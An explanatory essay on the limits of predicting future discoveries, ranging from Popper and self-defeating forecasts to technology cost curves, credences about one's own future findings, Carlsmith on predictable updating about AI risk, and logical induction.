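Scriven concluded that psychologists will never know enough to predict everything that other psychologists do. This is consistent with the footballer's behaviour having causes, and he thought that after the kick somebody could in principle explain exactly why the ball went where it did.

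David Lewis and Jane Shelby Richardson, in *Scriven on Human Unpredictability* (1966), found a hidden premise in this argument. They agreed that the goalkeeper cannot escape by working out a prediction and then reversing it, because however many times he reverses it, he must settle on a final prediction, which the footballer can duplicate. But the argument assumes that both of them have enough time to finish calculating, and Lewis and Richardson saw no reason to believe that this is possible. Each has to work out what the other will calculate, the goalkeeper to predict the footballer and the footballer to avoid the goalkeeper.

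Suppose that to predict the shot, the goalkeeper needs at least one more step of calculation than the footballer has, and that to find out the prediction, the footballer needs at least one more than the goalkeeper has. If the footballer has 1,000 steps, the goalkeeper needs 1,001, but then the footballer needs 1,002, and so on, so no pair of numbers is enough for both. If the goalkeeper has 5,000 steps and the footballer has 1,000, the footballer runs out of time and has to shoot without knowing the prediction, and the goalkeeper can foresee where he will shoot. If the numbers are the other way round, the goalkeeper has to guess.

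Scriven could suppose instead that the footballer has no limit and can always think for longer than the goalkeeper. Lewis and Richardson reply that if a chooser can be unlimited, so can a predictor. They allow calculations of any finite length but not endless ones, and when an unlimited predictor meets an unlimited chooser, neither ever finishes unless the hidden premise is true after all.

Lewis and Richardson accept that for any predictor there is some possible chooser it cannot predict, but they deny that there is a chooser no predictor could predict. They seem to be right, but their criticism does Popper's argument little harm. He needed only to show that no predictor inside the world can predict everything, and the weaker claim, which they accept, is enough for that. Wolpert's theorem and the example of the programmer also support only the weaker claim, since each predictor fails on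 something that a different predictor might get right.

The criticism is also weaker when a predictor tries to predict itself. The goalkeeper can beat the footballer with a faster computer, but a machine cannot have more computing power than itself. If it must calculate everything it will calculate and then take one more step, it will never finish.

A self-predictor also cannot hide its prediction from itself, and a prediction that isn't hidden can be made false. Takács describes a thought experiment, roughly the same as one by the philosopher Richard Holton, in which a superintelligent machine has to predict whether a red or a blue lamp will light up at noon. It must press a button at 11:59 if it expects blue, and leave the button alone if it expects red. A simple circuit detects whether the button was pressed and lights the lamp the machine didn't predict. The circuit makes no predictions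 and needs almost no computing power, but it defeats every predictor that has to announce its prediction in this way. The machine might be right every time if it could hide its prediction from the circuit.

### Forecasts that allow for their own effects

Takács concludes that self-prediction must always fail, adapting an argument from the British brain scientist Donald MacKay. Suppose that Peter's brain is deterministic and that his computer can calculate his next decision from the laws of nature and the state of his brain. When Peter reads the prediction, his brain changes, so the description the computer started from is out of date. The computer can calculate again from a new description, but reading the new prediction changes his brain again. On this argument, any prediction Peter reads is based on an outdated description of his brain.

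The argument shows that a prediction can affect Peter, but not that the prediction will be false. If the screen says that Peter will go to bed at eleven, he may read it and still go to bed at eleven. A clever enough computer could look for a prediction that will still be true after Peter has read it. Wolpert rejects an earlier claim that a prediction about someone cannot allow for the effect of his learning it. He points out that engineers have planning methods that allow for what a system will learn in the meantime.

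Pollsters had worried that publishing an election forecast might change the vote and make the forecast wrong, since some people like to vote for the winner and others like to support the underdog. The social scientist Herbert Simon proved that, under certain conditions, a pollster can account for this effect and publish a forecast that turns out to be exactly right. The economists Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani made a similar argument in 1954 about predicting social events.

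Suppose a candidate gets 40% of the vote if the published forecast gives her 0%, and every ten points in the forecast bring her another three points of support. If the forecast is *p*, her share of the vote is 0.40 + 0.30*p*. A pollster who publishes 40% will be wrong, because she will then get 52%. If he publishes 52%, he will be wrong again, because she will get 55.6%. But he can find a forecast that will be correct once published by solving *p* = 0.40 + 0.30*p*. This gives 0.70*p* = 0.40, so the correct forecast is about 57.1%.

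A forecast of this kind always exists if small changes in the forecast produce only small changes in the vote. The vote is at least 0 when the forecast is 0 and at most 1 when the forecast is 1, so as the forecast rises smoothly from 0 to 1, it must equal the vote at some point.

A pollster may have no correct forecast to publish if the vote changes abruptly in response to the forecast. Scriven objected that voters may react to the prediction that a candidate will win, which a forecast makes only once it passes 50%. Suppose that a candidate would get 55% of the vote if the forecast has him losing or level, but that 10% of all voters desert him if it has him winning, leaving him with 45%. Any forecast up to 50% is then too low, and any forecast above 50% is too high. If only 3% desert him, however, the pollster can predict 52% and be right. Scriven also pointed out that Simon's pollster succeeds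 because he knows, as the voters do not, how they would vote without a forecast and how a forecast will affect them. A voter rich enough to pay for the same research could make an exact prediction wrong.

Wolpert's device fails because its answers also jump, since it can answer only yes or no. Suppose instead that a machine designed to contradict every prediction has a dial it can set anywhere from 0 to 1, and that it responds to a prediction of *p* by setting the dial to 1 − *p*. A prediction of 0.5 is still correct, because the machine then sets the dial to 0.5.

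A system that forecasts its own results and then uses the forecast to plan its work has a problem similar to the pollster's. Suppose an AI system forecasts that its next version will score 70 on a test. It may decide that 70 is not good enough and do more work, so that the new version scores 80. The forecast was wrong only because the system did not allow for its own reaction. If its effort changes smoothly with the forecast, it can look for a score that it would still reach after forecasting it. If it abandons the project whenever the forecast falls below 75, there may be no such score.

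### From trick questions to discoveries

Popper wanted to show that people cannot predict their discoveries, but the answer to "Will your next answer be no?" is not a discovery. A historicist can therefore accept Wolpert's theorem without giving up anything he cares about. Suppose a machine had worked out every law of physics, every useful drug and every proof that mathematicians would ever want, but still got this question wrong. Although it would be a counterexample to Laplace, it would have very little left to learn.

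A better candidate for an unpredictable discovery comes from mathematics. In 2019 Andrew Booker and Andrew Sutherland found three 17-digit whole numbers, one of them negative, whose cubes add up to 42. The search took more than a million hours of computing time, and nobody knew beforehand whether it would succeed. A machine could run such a search for every equation that involves only whole numbers, addition and multiplication, trying larger and larger numbers for each. Could it predict which equations it will eventually solve?

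A machine that searches for whole-number solutions to polynomial equations with integer coefficients cannot always foresee whether its search will succeed. If it could, it would have a procedure that correctly decides, for every such equation, whether a solution exists. In 1970 Yuri Matiyasevich completed a proof that there is no such procedure. The result the machine fails to foresee here is the solution of an equation, which it will go on to find and which mathematicians would regard as a small discovery.

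This shows that some discoveries are unpredictable in the sense Popper wanted, for a machine with unlimited time to make them. It does not show that any particular discovery is unpredictable. For example, the machine can tell at once that it will never find a whole number whose square is 2, because 1 squared is too small and 2 squared is too large. It also does not show that the machine can't foresee what it will find in the next year. A machine a hundred times as fast could carry out the same year's search in less than four days. The original machine would need a shortcut to predict its own results, and Matiyasevich's theorem does not establish whether one exists for any given year.

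To apply the formal results to the next ten or fifty years, Popper therefore also has to assume that most research has no shortcut that would produce its results much sooner. This is plausible, because computer scientists believe that many kinds of search cannot be greatly shortened, although they have not proved it for most of them. If they are wrong, and finding a proof is never much harder than checking one, a machine could produce a large part of future mathematics sooner.

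Outside mathematics, a predictor's problem is usually the more ordinary one of lacking data. A chemist who wants to know whether a new compound is poisonous may be unable to work out the answer from what she knows, and has to test it. The proofs of Popper and Wolpert were meant to hold even for a predictor with perfect data and unlimited computing power, so they do little to explain why she cannot predict the result. They also do not rule out that she could predict it with better theories of how such compounds act on the body.

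The formal proof therefore rules out Laplace's intellect but is much less effective against Marx, who never claimed to foresee everything. Whether a predictor could foresee the discoveries that would prove a historical forecast wrong depends on how much of the work of discovery can be shortened and how much information about the world the predictor lacks.

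## Knowing that a discovery will come without knowing what it is

People may know a good deal about a discovery before anyone makes it. In 1908 the Scottish engineer Alan Campbell-Swinton described in a letter to *Nature* how television might work. One beam of electrons would scan a picture, and another, at the receiving end, would redraw it. He admitted that he knew of no light-sensitive material good enough for the job, but he thought television would become possible if somebody found one. Engineers were building sets on this plan by the 1930s.

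Campbell-Swinton went further than the people in Mises Wire's example, who foresaw television without understanding how to build a set. A forecaster can try to predict at least five things about an invention such as television:

- its content, meaning a design that works;
- that somebody will make it;
- when they will make it;
- what it will make possible, such as watching a play from home;
- how fast inventions of its kind arrive, or how fast they get better and cheaper.

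Popper's short argument applies only to predicting a discovery's content, because only that prediction requires having the design. Campbell-Swinton had part of the content and could say which part was missing. The other four predictions need other evidence, such as the record of past inventions or the skill of the people doing the work.

### What a discovery will achieve

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer on the dangers of AI, has used a chess game to show how someone can predict a result without predicting the steps that lead to it. Suppose Garry Kasparov, the former world champion, plays a beginner. A spectator who plays badly cannot predict Kasparov's moves, because if she could, she could play as well as he does. But she can be almost certain that he will win, because she knows his record and that he is choosing his moves in order to win.

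The chemist William Crookes made a prediction of this kind about fertiliser in 1898, eleven years before Haber's demonstration. He warned that demand for wheat would outrun supply within a few decades, and said that chemists could prevent this by finding a cheap way to make fertiliser from nitrogen in the air. He expected them to use electric arcs. A Norwegian company made fertiliser that way for a time, but Haber's method was much cheaper. Crookes correctly predicted what the discovery would make possible, but was wrong about the process.

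Chess is a favourable case because the spectator knows that Kasparov can win, whereas researchers often do not know whether their goal is possible. Isaac Newton was as able as anyone alive and spent years on alchemy, but a spectator who trusted his skill and predicted that he would make gold would have been wrong. Crookes had better grounds, since chemists already knew that sparks could make nitrogen combine with oxygen. They lacked a cheap way to do it on a large scale.

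### Knowing that there is an answer

It is possible to be nearly certain that a proof exists, and that a particular person has it, without learning how it goes. In the 1980s computer scientists invented zero-knowledge proofs, which convince a checker that someone has a proof without conveying the proof. Suppose Anna claims that she can colour a certain map with three colours so that no two neighbouring countries share a colour, and Ben doubts it. They can settle the matter like this:

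1. Anna colours the map in private, after shuffling at random which colour plays which part, and covers every country with a coin.
2. Ben picks any border, and Anna lifts the coins on the two countries beside it.
3. Ben checks that the two colours differ.
4. They start again with a new shuffle, as many times as Ben likes.

If Anna has no such colouring, at least one border must have the same colour on both sides. On a map with 100 borders, Ben then has at least a 1% chance of catching her in each round, so her chance of going uncaught for 1,000 rounds is at most about 1 in 23,000. But if she passes every round, Ben has seen only pairs of different colours in a random order, which he could have made up himself, so he is no better at colouring the map than before. In 1986 Oded Goldreich, Silvio Micali and Avi Wigderson showed that, with codes in place of the coins, the method extends to any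 proof that a computer can check quickly.

If Anna promises to publish a theorem's proof on Friday, Ben can predict on Monday that everybody will have it by the weekend. He already knows that the theorem is true, but he could not write any of the proof himself. A defender of Popper can correctly reply that Anna already has the proof, so it is not future knowledge for the two of them together. Relying on someone else's word therefore doesn't help a predictor working alone, because somebody has to make the discovery before anyone can vouch for it.

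Mathematicians seldom have such a guarantee, but they often know exactly which question a discovery will answer. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) introduced a test for AI systems made up of 68 such questions, all unsolved in August 2026. The Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős posed or popularised them, and the mathematician Thomas Bloom chose them for their interest and difficulty. A model must prove or disprove each one in Lean, a language that lets a computer check proofs.

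One of the problems is to find the smallest number of colours needed to colour every point of a flat plane so that no two points exactly one unit apart share a colour. Mathematicians know that the answer is 5, 6 or 7, so Adamczewski and Bloom (2026), in *FrontierMath Erdős*, turned the problem into three conjectures, one for each number. They note that the usual axioms of mathematics may not settle the question. If the axioms do settle it, anybody can write down the answer today by listing all three numbers, but, as with the printout of every possible text, they don't yet have a reason to pick one of them.

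Epoch AI knew the questions but did not know which of them a model would solve. Five models each had one attempt at each of 68 problems, with a budget of $300 and 72 hours of working time. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved two, and the other four models solved none. When the researchers gave Astra more attempts with larger budgets, it solved one problem on all six attempts but two others on only one in three attempts. So even people who have both the question and the model may not know whether the next attempt will succeed.

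### How long conjectures stay open

The date of a discovery is usually harder to predict than the fact that it will come. Bergal's *Resolutions of mathematical conjectures over time*, written for the research group AI Impacts, reports data on how long mathematicians take to settle a conjecture. In 2014 the group collected conjectures mentioned on Wikipedia, with the dates when they were posed and resolved, and in 2020 it updated the list. Many of the conjectures were still open. Leaving them out would have made the typical time look too short, so the group used a standard statistical method that counts each open conjecture as lasting at least as long as it had already been open.

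An exponential curve with a half-life of 117 years fitted the data closely, so about half of the conjectures were still open 117 years after they were posed. If the curve is right, a conjecture has about a 6% chance of being resolved in any given decade, however long it has already been open. The date for a single conjecture is therefore very uncertain, with the middle 90% of waiting times running from about 9 years to about 500.

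The half-life is also uncertain, and Bergal gives no margin of error for it. People may be more likely to remember an old conjecture if somebody solved it, which would make the half-life look too short. A conjecture may also become famous because it is hard, which would make the half-life look too long.

The rate of discovery can be easier to predict than the date of any one discovery. Of 100 new conjectures with this half-life, about 50 will be resolved within 117 years, and if they are resolved independently, the number will very probably be between 40 and 60. A forecaster can predict this without knowing which ones will be resolved, or how.

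But conjectures are not resolved independently when someone finds a new way to attack many of them at once. In May 2026, OpenAI published a counterexample to the unit distance conjecture, which had been open since 1946 (The Decoder, *AI keeps cracking unsolved math problems, and mathematicians have mixed feelings*). By 29 October, people and AI systems had solved 17 of the 68 problems in Epoch AI's test (*FrontierMath Erdős*, 2026). Many of those solutions were among the more than 700 proofs that OpenAI released that month.

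A half-life of 117 years implies that about a tenth of one problem should have been resolved in those three months (68 problems, at 0.6% a year each, for a quarter of a year). The comparison is rough, because the two lists contain different kinds of conjecture. But Bloom had chosen his for their difficulty, so if anything they should have lasted longer. He estimated that AI systems had solved only three to five Erdős problems of this standard before August. A forecaster who relied on either record would have badly underestimated the rate, even with accurate data about the past.

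### How fast technologies get cheaper

Industrial costs are a better test of whether anyone can forecast a rate, because they usually fall through many small improvements and statisticians have recorded them for decades. Farmer and Lafond (2015) admit in *How predictable is technological progress* that forecasting innovation may seem contradictory, since people generally think of innovations as unanticipated. They collected yearly costs for 66 technologies, from transistors to milk, and kept the 53 whose costs had clearly fallen.

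For each technology, they pretended to be in some past year and looked only at the previous five yearly changes in cost. They calculated the average rate of change, extended it forward by up to 20 years, and compared the result with what happened. This gave them 6,391 forecasts, none of which used information about what engineers were inventing.

They assumed that each year's cost changes by a fixed average percentage plus a random shock, and that the shocks accumulate. If *m* is the number of past yearly changes that a forecaster uses and *τ* is the number of years ahead, the average squared error (measured on the logarithm of the cost) should then grow in proportion to

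*τ* + *τ*²/*m*

The first term comes from future shocks and would remain even if the forecaster knew the average rate exactly. The second comes from estimating that rate from only a few years of data. With five past changes, the sum is 1.2 for a forecast one year ahead and 100 for a forecast 20 years ahead, so the typical error grows about ninefold.

The real errors grew in about this way. They were larger than independent shocks would have produced, because a year of unusually fast progress tended to be followed by another, and Farmer and Lafond adjusted their formula to allow for this. Beyond about 11 years, there were signs that costs fell a little more slowly than forecast.

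Solar panel prices show how wide the forecast errors are. The price fell from about $1,910 per watt in 1956 to $0.82 in 2013, both in 2013 dollars. Using 33 years of data, the adjusted formula gives a median price of about 15 cents in 2030, with a 95% range from about 2 cents to about $1.18. Farmer and Lafond estimated a chance of about 5% that the price would be no lower in 2030 than in 2013. A government could use such a forecast to decide whether to support solar power, but the range is too wide for setting a budget.

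Knowing how much manufacturers will produce does not seem to remove most of the error in forecasts of a technology's cost. Wright's law holds that cost falls by a fixed percentage each time total production doubles. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress* (2017) compares forecasts based on this law with forecasts that only extend the cost trend. The Wright forecasts used figures for future production, which no real forecaster would have, but the two methods' errors were still highly correlated.

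The errors also tend to be larger where progress is faster. Across the 53 technologies, the typical yearly shock was roughly three-quarters as large as the average yearly improvement, so a fast-moving technology such as computer memory had a much less certain future cost than milk. (People who forecast AI capabilities also extend fast-moving curves.)

The test makes the method look better than it would have been in practice, because Farmer and Lafond dropped 13 technologies whose costs had not clearly fallen over the whole period. A forecaster in the past could not have known which ones to drop. One of them was nuclear electricity, which grew more expensive. Asking experts was not obviously better, since for several decades their forecasts of American nuclear costs were too low by about a factor of three.

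### Planning for a future that nobody can describe

Max Daniel and Vaden Masrani, then a graduate student in machine learning, disagreed over whether Popper's argument rules out long-term forecasts. Much of their dispute comes from the difference between predicting what will be discovered and predicting other things about discoveries. Daniel's counterexample was climate change, which people plan for even though by 2100 they will have learned a great deal about energy and the climate that nobody can state today.

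In *Why longtermism isn't an idea that could save one hundred billion trillion*, Masrani answers that climate forecasts rest on physical laws, which hold everywhere and always, while forecasts about AI rest on trends, which can stop. Carbon dioxide traps heat, and warmer air can hold more water vapour, which traps more heat. No comparable law implies that computers must keep getting cheaper. He compares people who extend such trends to a parent who sees a child grow one foot in its first year and two in its second, and concludes that the child will be fifty feet tall at fifty.

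Masrani is right that a trend doesn't justify arbitrarily long forecasts. If solar panels kept getting 10% cheaper every year until 2113, a 400-watt panel would cost less than a cent, which is too little to cover the glass. The cost record doesn't show when the decline will slow, and Farmer and Lafond tested their method only up to 20 years ahead.

But climate forecasts need trends as well as laws. Scientists can use physics to estimate how much a given amount of carbon dioxide will warm the planet, but emissions depend on things like the price of solar panels, which no one in 1956 could have worked out from physical laws. Climate scientists therefore calculate the warming for several possible paths of emissions, which is the conditional kind of prediction that Popper allowed. Scientists' confidence also varies across the physical claims. Masrani himself cites a 2008 survey in which 94% of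 climate scientists agreed that the climate was changing, but only 19% thought that computer models did a good job of projecting sea levels fifty years ahead.

Daniel is right that people can plan for future discoveries without knowing what they will be. Engineers can build a sea wall with foundations strong enough to support a higher wall later, without knowing what their successors will learn about the ice sheets. They only need to expect that somebody will learn something that matters. But he also holds that forecasts about climate and about AI differ only in degree.

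Daniel had defended this view in an earlier exchange. In *A case against strong longtermism*, Masrani had argued that because there are infinitely many possible futures, nobody can say how many people to expect in them. Daniel objected that the same reasoning would stop him from estimating how many guests would come to his Christmas party, since any guest might shout any number, which gives the party infinitely many possible futures too. He can ignore what the guests shout because he cares only about how many there are. Likewise, he argued, a forecaster can ignore almost everything about the future and ask only how many people will be alive, or in which year somebody will build an AI that transforms society.

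This is a good reply to the argument about infinity, and Yudkowsky's spectator reasons the same way when she ignores the individual moves and predicts the winner. But it shows only that the question makes sense. Daniel knows whom he has invited and how often his friends let him down, and the spectator knows Kasparov's record, whereas nobody has a record of societies that built a transforming AI.

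Masrani argues in *A response to the EA forum (part 2/4)* that people may assign whatever probabilities they find useful, but must defend them with data or a physical theory. By this reasonable standard, Farmer and Lafond's forecasts are legitimate for about 20 years, and a forecast of the population in a trillion years is not. Masrani goes too far when he says that Popper's proof makes a theory of society's long-term future impossible, because Popper ruled out only unconditional forecasts of what new knowledge may change. He also calls the prediction that people will build human-level AI within fifty years "completely nonsensical". That prediction may be badly supported, but the short argument does not apply to it, because it is only a prediction that a discovery will come and roughly when.

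The two men also disagree about what went wrong with *The Population Bomb*, the 1968 book in which the biologist Paul Ehrlich predicted mass famines in the 1970s. Daniel thinks it shows the danger of planning only around the parts of the future that seem predictable, while Masrani thinks it shows the danger of treating a trend as a law. The two explanations are compatible. Ehrlich projected population growth, which he could measure, but allowed too little for the new kinds of wheat and rice that plant breeders would develop. Nobody could have described these crops in advance, but a forecaster who leaves out a discovery for that reason is in effect predicting that it will not come. Ehrlich could have looked at how fast harvests had been growing and allowed for similar growth in the future.

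## Assigning probabilities to one's own future findings

Ehrlich could have estimated how likely plant breeders were to find better crops. Such an estimate is a credence, a number between 0 and 1 that measures how strongly somebody believes something. A forecaster can also ask what her credence will be after the breeders report their results. Probability theory limits what she can expect that later credence to be, and the limit resembles Popper's remark that nobody can anticipate today what people will know only tomorrow.

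### The average of later opinions

Suppose an engineer has a credence of 0.30 that a new method of training AI models works. She can try it on a small model first. This test comes out positive with probability 0.8 if the method works and 0.1 if it does not.

Out of 1,000 methods that look as promising as this one, she would expect about 300 to work. Of those, 240 pass the test, as do 70 of the 700 that do not work. So 310 methods pass, and 240 of them, or 77.4%, work. Of the 690 that fail, 60, or 8.7%, work. Her credence that the method works will therefore rise to 0.774 after a positive result or fall to 0.087 after a negative one.

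She expects a positive result with probability 0.31 and a negative one with probability 0.69. The average of her later credences is 0.31 × 0.774 + 0.69 × 0.087 = 0.30, which is the credence she has now. This is not a coincidence. If *H* is the statement that the method works and *E* is a positive result, then

P(*H*) = P(*H* and *E*) + P(*H* and not *E*)

= P(*E*) × P(*H* given *E*) + P(not *E*) × P(*H* given not *E*)

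The first line holds because *H* can be true only with *E* or without it. The second line follows from the definition of conditional probability and is the average of her two possible later credences, provided she moves to P(*H* given *E*) when she sees *E*. The same calculation works for any number of possible results.

Yudkowsky's *Conservation of Expected Evidence*, which is named after this rule, illustrates it with an example from Friedrich Spee, who heard the confessions of many women accused of witchcraft. If an accused woman ran away, her accusers took it as proof of guilt. If she stayed, they said the devil had held her back. But if running away made her guilt more likely, then staying must have made it less likely, because otherwise the average of the two later credences would be higher than the accusers' initial credence.

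The engineer can be certain that her credence will change, and the average size of the change is about 0.29. She also knows that her credence is more than twice as likely to fall as to rise. But a rise would be more than twice as large as a fall, so her expected net change is zero.

If she were certain that the test would come out positive, her credence would already be 0.774. Popper was right in the sense that anyone who knows what she will conclude has already concluded it. But the engineer has written down both possible conclusions, with the reasons for each, and lacks only the test result that will decide between them. She can do this because she has already thought of the method. The calculation leaves out possibilities she has not thought of.

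### What a test is worth

Suppose that adopting the method earns the engineer's company $10 million if it works and loses it $5 million if it does not. Without the test, adopting it has an expected value of 0.30 × 10 − 0.70 × 5 = −0.5 million dollars, so she should not adopt it, which gives 0. With the test, she can adopt the method only if the result is positive, in which case the expected value is 0.774 × 10 − 0.226 × 5, or about 6.61 million. A positive result has probability 0.31, so the test is worth about 0.31 × 6.61 = 2.05 million before she knows the result. A test that never made mistakes would be worth 3 million.

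The test's value comes entirely from the chance that its result will change her decision. She should adopt the method only if her credence is above one third, the point at which the expected gain equals the expected loss. If she had started with a credence of 0.05, even a positive result would have raised it only to about 0.30, so she would have rejected the method either way and the test would have had no value.

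The British statistician I. J. Good proved in 1967 that evidence that costs nothing never has negative expected value for a reasoner whose credences and preferences are coherent. After the test, the engineer can still do whatever she would have done without it, so the result can't make her worse off on average. Torsell (2024), in *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*, traces the argument to a 1931 paper by the Polish philosopher Janina Hosiasson and adds that the Cambridge philosopher Frank Ramsey had also reached the result in an unpublished note.

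A research manager can assign a value to a finding before anyone has made it. This doesn't conflict with Popper's argument, because the value depends only on the possible results and their probabilities. But the calculation requires an exact credence for each result, which is hard to justify for a new kind of invention. Some philosophers think that a person with little evidence should have a range of credences, such as 0.1 to 0.6, and *Can free evidence be bad?* shows that Good's theorem does not hold for such people under the main accounts of how they should make decisions.

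A fair coin and a playing card illustrate this. Anna has tossed the coin but can't see how it landed. She has no idea whether the card is red or black, so her credence that it is red covers the whole range from 0 to 1. She has a bet that wins $12 on heads and loses $10 on tails, which is worth $1 to her on average. Ben, who has seen both, offers to tell her whether they match (heads with red, or tails with black). If he says they match, the coin is heads exactly when the card is red, so her credence in heads now also covers the whole range from 0 to 1. The same happens if he says they don't match. If Anna judges bets by the least favorable credence in her range, she will then give up a good bet whatever Ben says, so she would rather he didn't tell her.

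### Trusting a later opinion

In 1984 the philosopher Bas van Fraassen proposed a more general rule, the reflection principle. If a person supposes that her credence in a statement *A* will be *x* tomorrow, then on that supposition her credence in *A* today should also be *x*. In symbols,

P_now(*A* given that P_later(*A*) = *x*) = *x*

The rule about averages follows from this. But the reflection principle is stronger, because it covers any change of opinion, whatever causes it.

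Van Fraassen defended it with an argument about bets. Suppose the engineer's credence in the method is 0.30 today, and she is certain that it will be 0.60 by Friday. Today she sells a bookmaker a 30-cent ticket that pays $1 if the method works, and on Friday she buys it back for 60 cents. She considers each price fair when she accepts it, but she loses 30 cents whether or not the method works.

Critics replied that people sometimes have good reason to distrust their later opinions. Homer's Ulysses knew that the sirens' song would make him want to steer towards them, so he had his crew tie him to the mast. He would have been foolish to conclude beforehand that steering towards them was a good idea. In his answer to the critics, van Fraassen (1995) observed that most of their examples, like this one, involved somebody who foresees that his judgement will fail.

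Ulysses could lose money to a bookmaker who followed him past the sirens, but this would show only that the song had damaged his judgement, not that his earlier beliefs were wrong. He could protect himself by refusing to bet while the sirens sang, without changing what he believed on shore. The argument about bets therefore seems to work only when the person accepts the change of opinion as learning.

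Forgetting is a more ordinary exception. Someone who had soup for lunch today is certain of it, and she should stay certain today even though she knows that in a year she will have no idea what she ate. Spohn (2023), in *A Generalization of the Reflection Principle*, treats the original principle as a rule about learning and other changes for the better, and adds a backward-looking rule for changes such as forgetting. This addition is natural, since a person who reads in her old diary that she had soup should believe it.

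Van Fraassen also kept the principle because he thought that a person who states a credence is making a commitment, a little like a promise. Green and Hitchcock's *Reflections on reflection* (1994) contrasts this with the view that she is only describing her state of mind. On van Fraassen's view, saying "my credence is 0.30, but I expect it to drift up to 0.60" is like making a promise and adding that one expects to break it. But people can foresee that they will break a promise, for instance when they know they are about to be drugged, and then it is better to warn others than to pretend they will keep it.

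A self-improving AI system may expect two kinds of change in its credences. New experimental results should change them in a way it can endorse now. Further training might instead make it more confident only because the training rewards confident answers, and it should not adopt that confidence in advance. To use the reflection principle, the system has to judge which kind of change it expects.

### Worry that people can see coming

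The philosopher Joe Carlsmith applied these ideas to people's fears about AI in *Predictable updating about AI risk* (2023). He had noticed that after the release of a new model such as GPT-4, many previously unconcerned people became much more worried that misaligned AI (roughly, AI with goals its makers did not intend) would cause a catastrophe. He accepts that this makes sense if they did not expect AI to improve so fast, or if they learned something else unexpected, such as that experts were signing letters of concern and quitting their jobs.

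But people who already expect better models have less excuse for waiting. Suppose a woman's credence in a catastrophe is 10%, and she is 90% sure that next year's model will be far better than this year's. Her present credence should equal her average later credence. Since her credence can't fall below zero if the model disappoints her, an impressive model can raise it to at most 0.10/0.90, or about 11%. If she knows that an impressive model would raise it to 20%, then her average later credence is at least 18%, and her present 10% is too low. Carlsmith advises asking how worried people will feel when they can see advanced AI up close, and worrying accordingly now.

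Under the rule, a person's worry can rise several times in a row without her having made a mistake. Someone who thought each of three releases equally likely to reassure or alarm her has a one in eight chance of being alarmed by all three. She would be making a mistake if she expected the next release to alarm her too but did not change her credence now.

It is harder to judge whether the later fear will be a better opinion or a misleading one. A nervous flyer knows that she will think the plane is about to crash when it shakes, but she also knows that turbulence almost never brings down an airliner, so she has no reason to be afraid before the flight. A smoker may know the statistics on lung cancer and ignore them until he meets somebody who is dying of it. The meeting tells him almost nothing new about his own risk, but his later opinion is better because he now takes the statistics seriously.

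Carlsmith's advice assumes that people who have seen advanced AI will be more like the smoker. This is plausible when their fear comes from what the new model can do, which is relevant to the danger, but less plausible when they are alarmed mainly because it talks like a person.

### What a perfect reasoner already knows

The engineer makes her discovery by running a test. Mathematicians often make discoveries just by thinking, and the model that fits her case does not fit those discoveries.

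*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) distinguishes two kinds of uncertainty using the example of someone who knows a computer's program but not what it will print. The output may depend on a coin toss they did not see. Or they may know the input too, but not have had time to work out the result, such as whether the 87,653rd digit of π is odd or even. Thinking longer can resolve only the second kind of uncertainty.

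Standard probability theory allows only the first kind of uncertainty. Under its laws, if *A* implies *B*, then *B* must be at least as probable as *A*. If the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7, that follows from arithmetic alone, so every true statement implies it, including 1 + 1 = 2. A perfect Bayesian, who obeys all the laws of probability, must therefore be as sure that the digit is a 7 as that 1 + 1 = 2. If the digit is not a 7, he must be equally sure of that. The same holds for every theorem, so no mathematical proof can surprise him.

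A perfect Bayesian gains nothing by thinking, since thinking can't change any of its credences. This model of reasoning therefore can't explain why mathematical research is useful. It also can't account for a case that Garrabrant and colleagues discuss, the twin prime conjecture, which holds that infinitely many pairs of primes differ by 2. In 2013 Yitang Zhang proved that infinitely many pairs differ by less than 70 million. Mathematicians felt that this made the conjecture more likely, but a perfect Bayesian's credence in it would already have been 0 or 1, assuming that the axioms settle the question.

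Old evidence raises a similar difficulty. Astronomers had known about the oddity in Mercury's orbit for decades when Einstein found that general relativity explained it, and physicists still counted it strongly in the theory's favour. A perfect Bayesian would have compared every possible theory with the orbit from the start, so it could never think of a new theory and find that an old observation supports it.

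One way to repair the model is to apply the law about *A* and *B* only once somebody has proved that *A* implies *B*, much as the philosopher Ian Hacking proposed in 1967. As Garrabrant and colleagues point out, this leaves open what the credences should be before anyone has found the proof. A reasoner could be certain both that a program will print 0 and that it will print 1, and correct himself only when the program finishes.

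### A market in unproved theorems

Garrabrant and colleagues fill this gap with a method they call logical induction. They describe it as a stock market:

- Every mathematical statement has a share, which is worth $1 if the statement is true and nothing if it is false. The reasoner sets a price for the share each day, and the price is its credence.
- A slow prover publishes more theorems every day. For example, by day *n* it might have published every theorem that has a proof of at most *n* characters.
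- Traders are computer programs that look at the prices so far and decide what to buy and sell. They may think for longer each day, but only for a time that grows no faster than some fixed power of the number of days.
- A trader exploits the market if its possible losses have a limit but its possible gains do not, judging its shares by every combination of truths that the published theorems have not ruled out.

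The reasoner is a logical inductor if no trader of this kind can exploit its prices. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that a computer program can meet this condition.

Suppose the reasoner always prices "1 + 1 = 2" at 50 cents, and a trader buys one share a day. If the prover publishes the theorem on day 10, the trader has risked $5 and makes 50 cents on every share. Its total profit grows without limit as it keeps buying, so the reasoner is not a logical inductor. A trader can also profit without knowing what a statement means. If a statement and its negation each cost 40 cents, the trader can buy one share of each for 80 cents and is sure to get $1 back.

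Such a reasoner can learn to believe theorems long before anybody proves them. For example, a slow program might print 0, 1 or 2 for every number it receives, although nobody can prove that it always will. For each number *n*, the statement "given *n*, the program prints 0, 1 or 2" is a theorem, because running the program on *n* proves it. But the runs might take one day for the first number, ten for the second and a hundred for the third.

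Suppose the reasoner keeps pricing the *n*th statement below 95 cents on day *n*. A trader can buy a share, wait for the run to finish, collect $1, and then buy a share in a later statement. It makes at least 5 cents each time and never risks more than $1, so over time it exploits the market. A logical inductor's price for the *n*th statement on day *n* must therefore eventually stay above 95 cents. The same argument works for 99 cents, and it holds even if the prover will need a thousand years to confirm the statement.

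Garrabrant and colleagues compare this with G. H. Hardy's growing trust in the Indian mathematician Srinivasa Ramanujan, who often produced formulas without proofs. Once Hardy had verified enough of them, he had reason to believe the next one before he could prove it. When no pattern helps, the reasoner relies on frequencies. For example, if the late digits of π are as hard to predict as they seem, it learns to assign a probability of about 10% to the claim that the *n*th digit is a 7.

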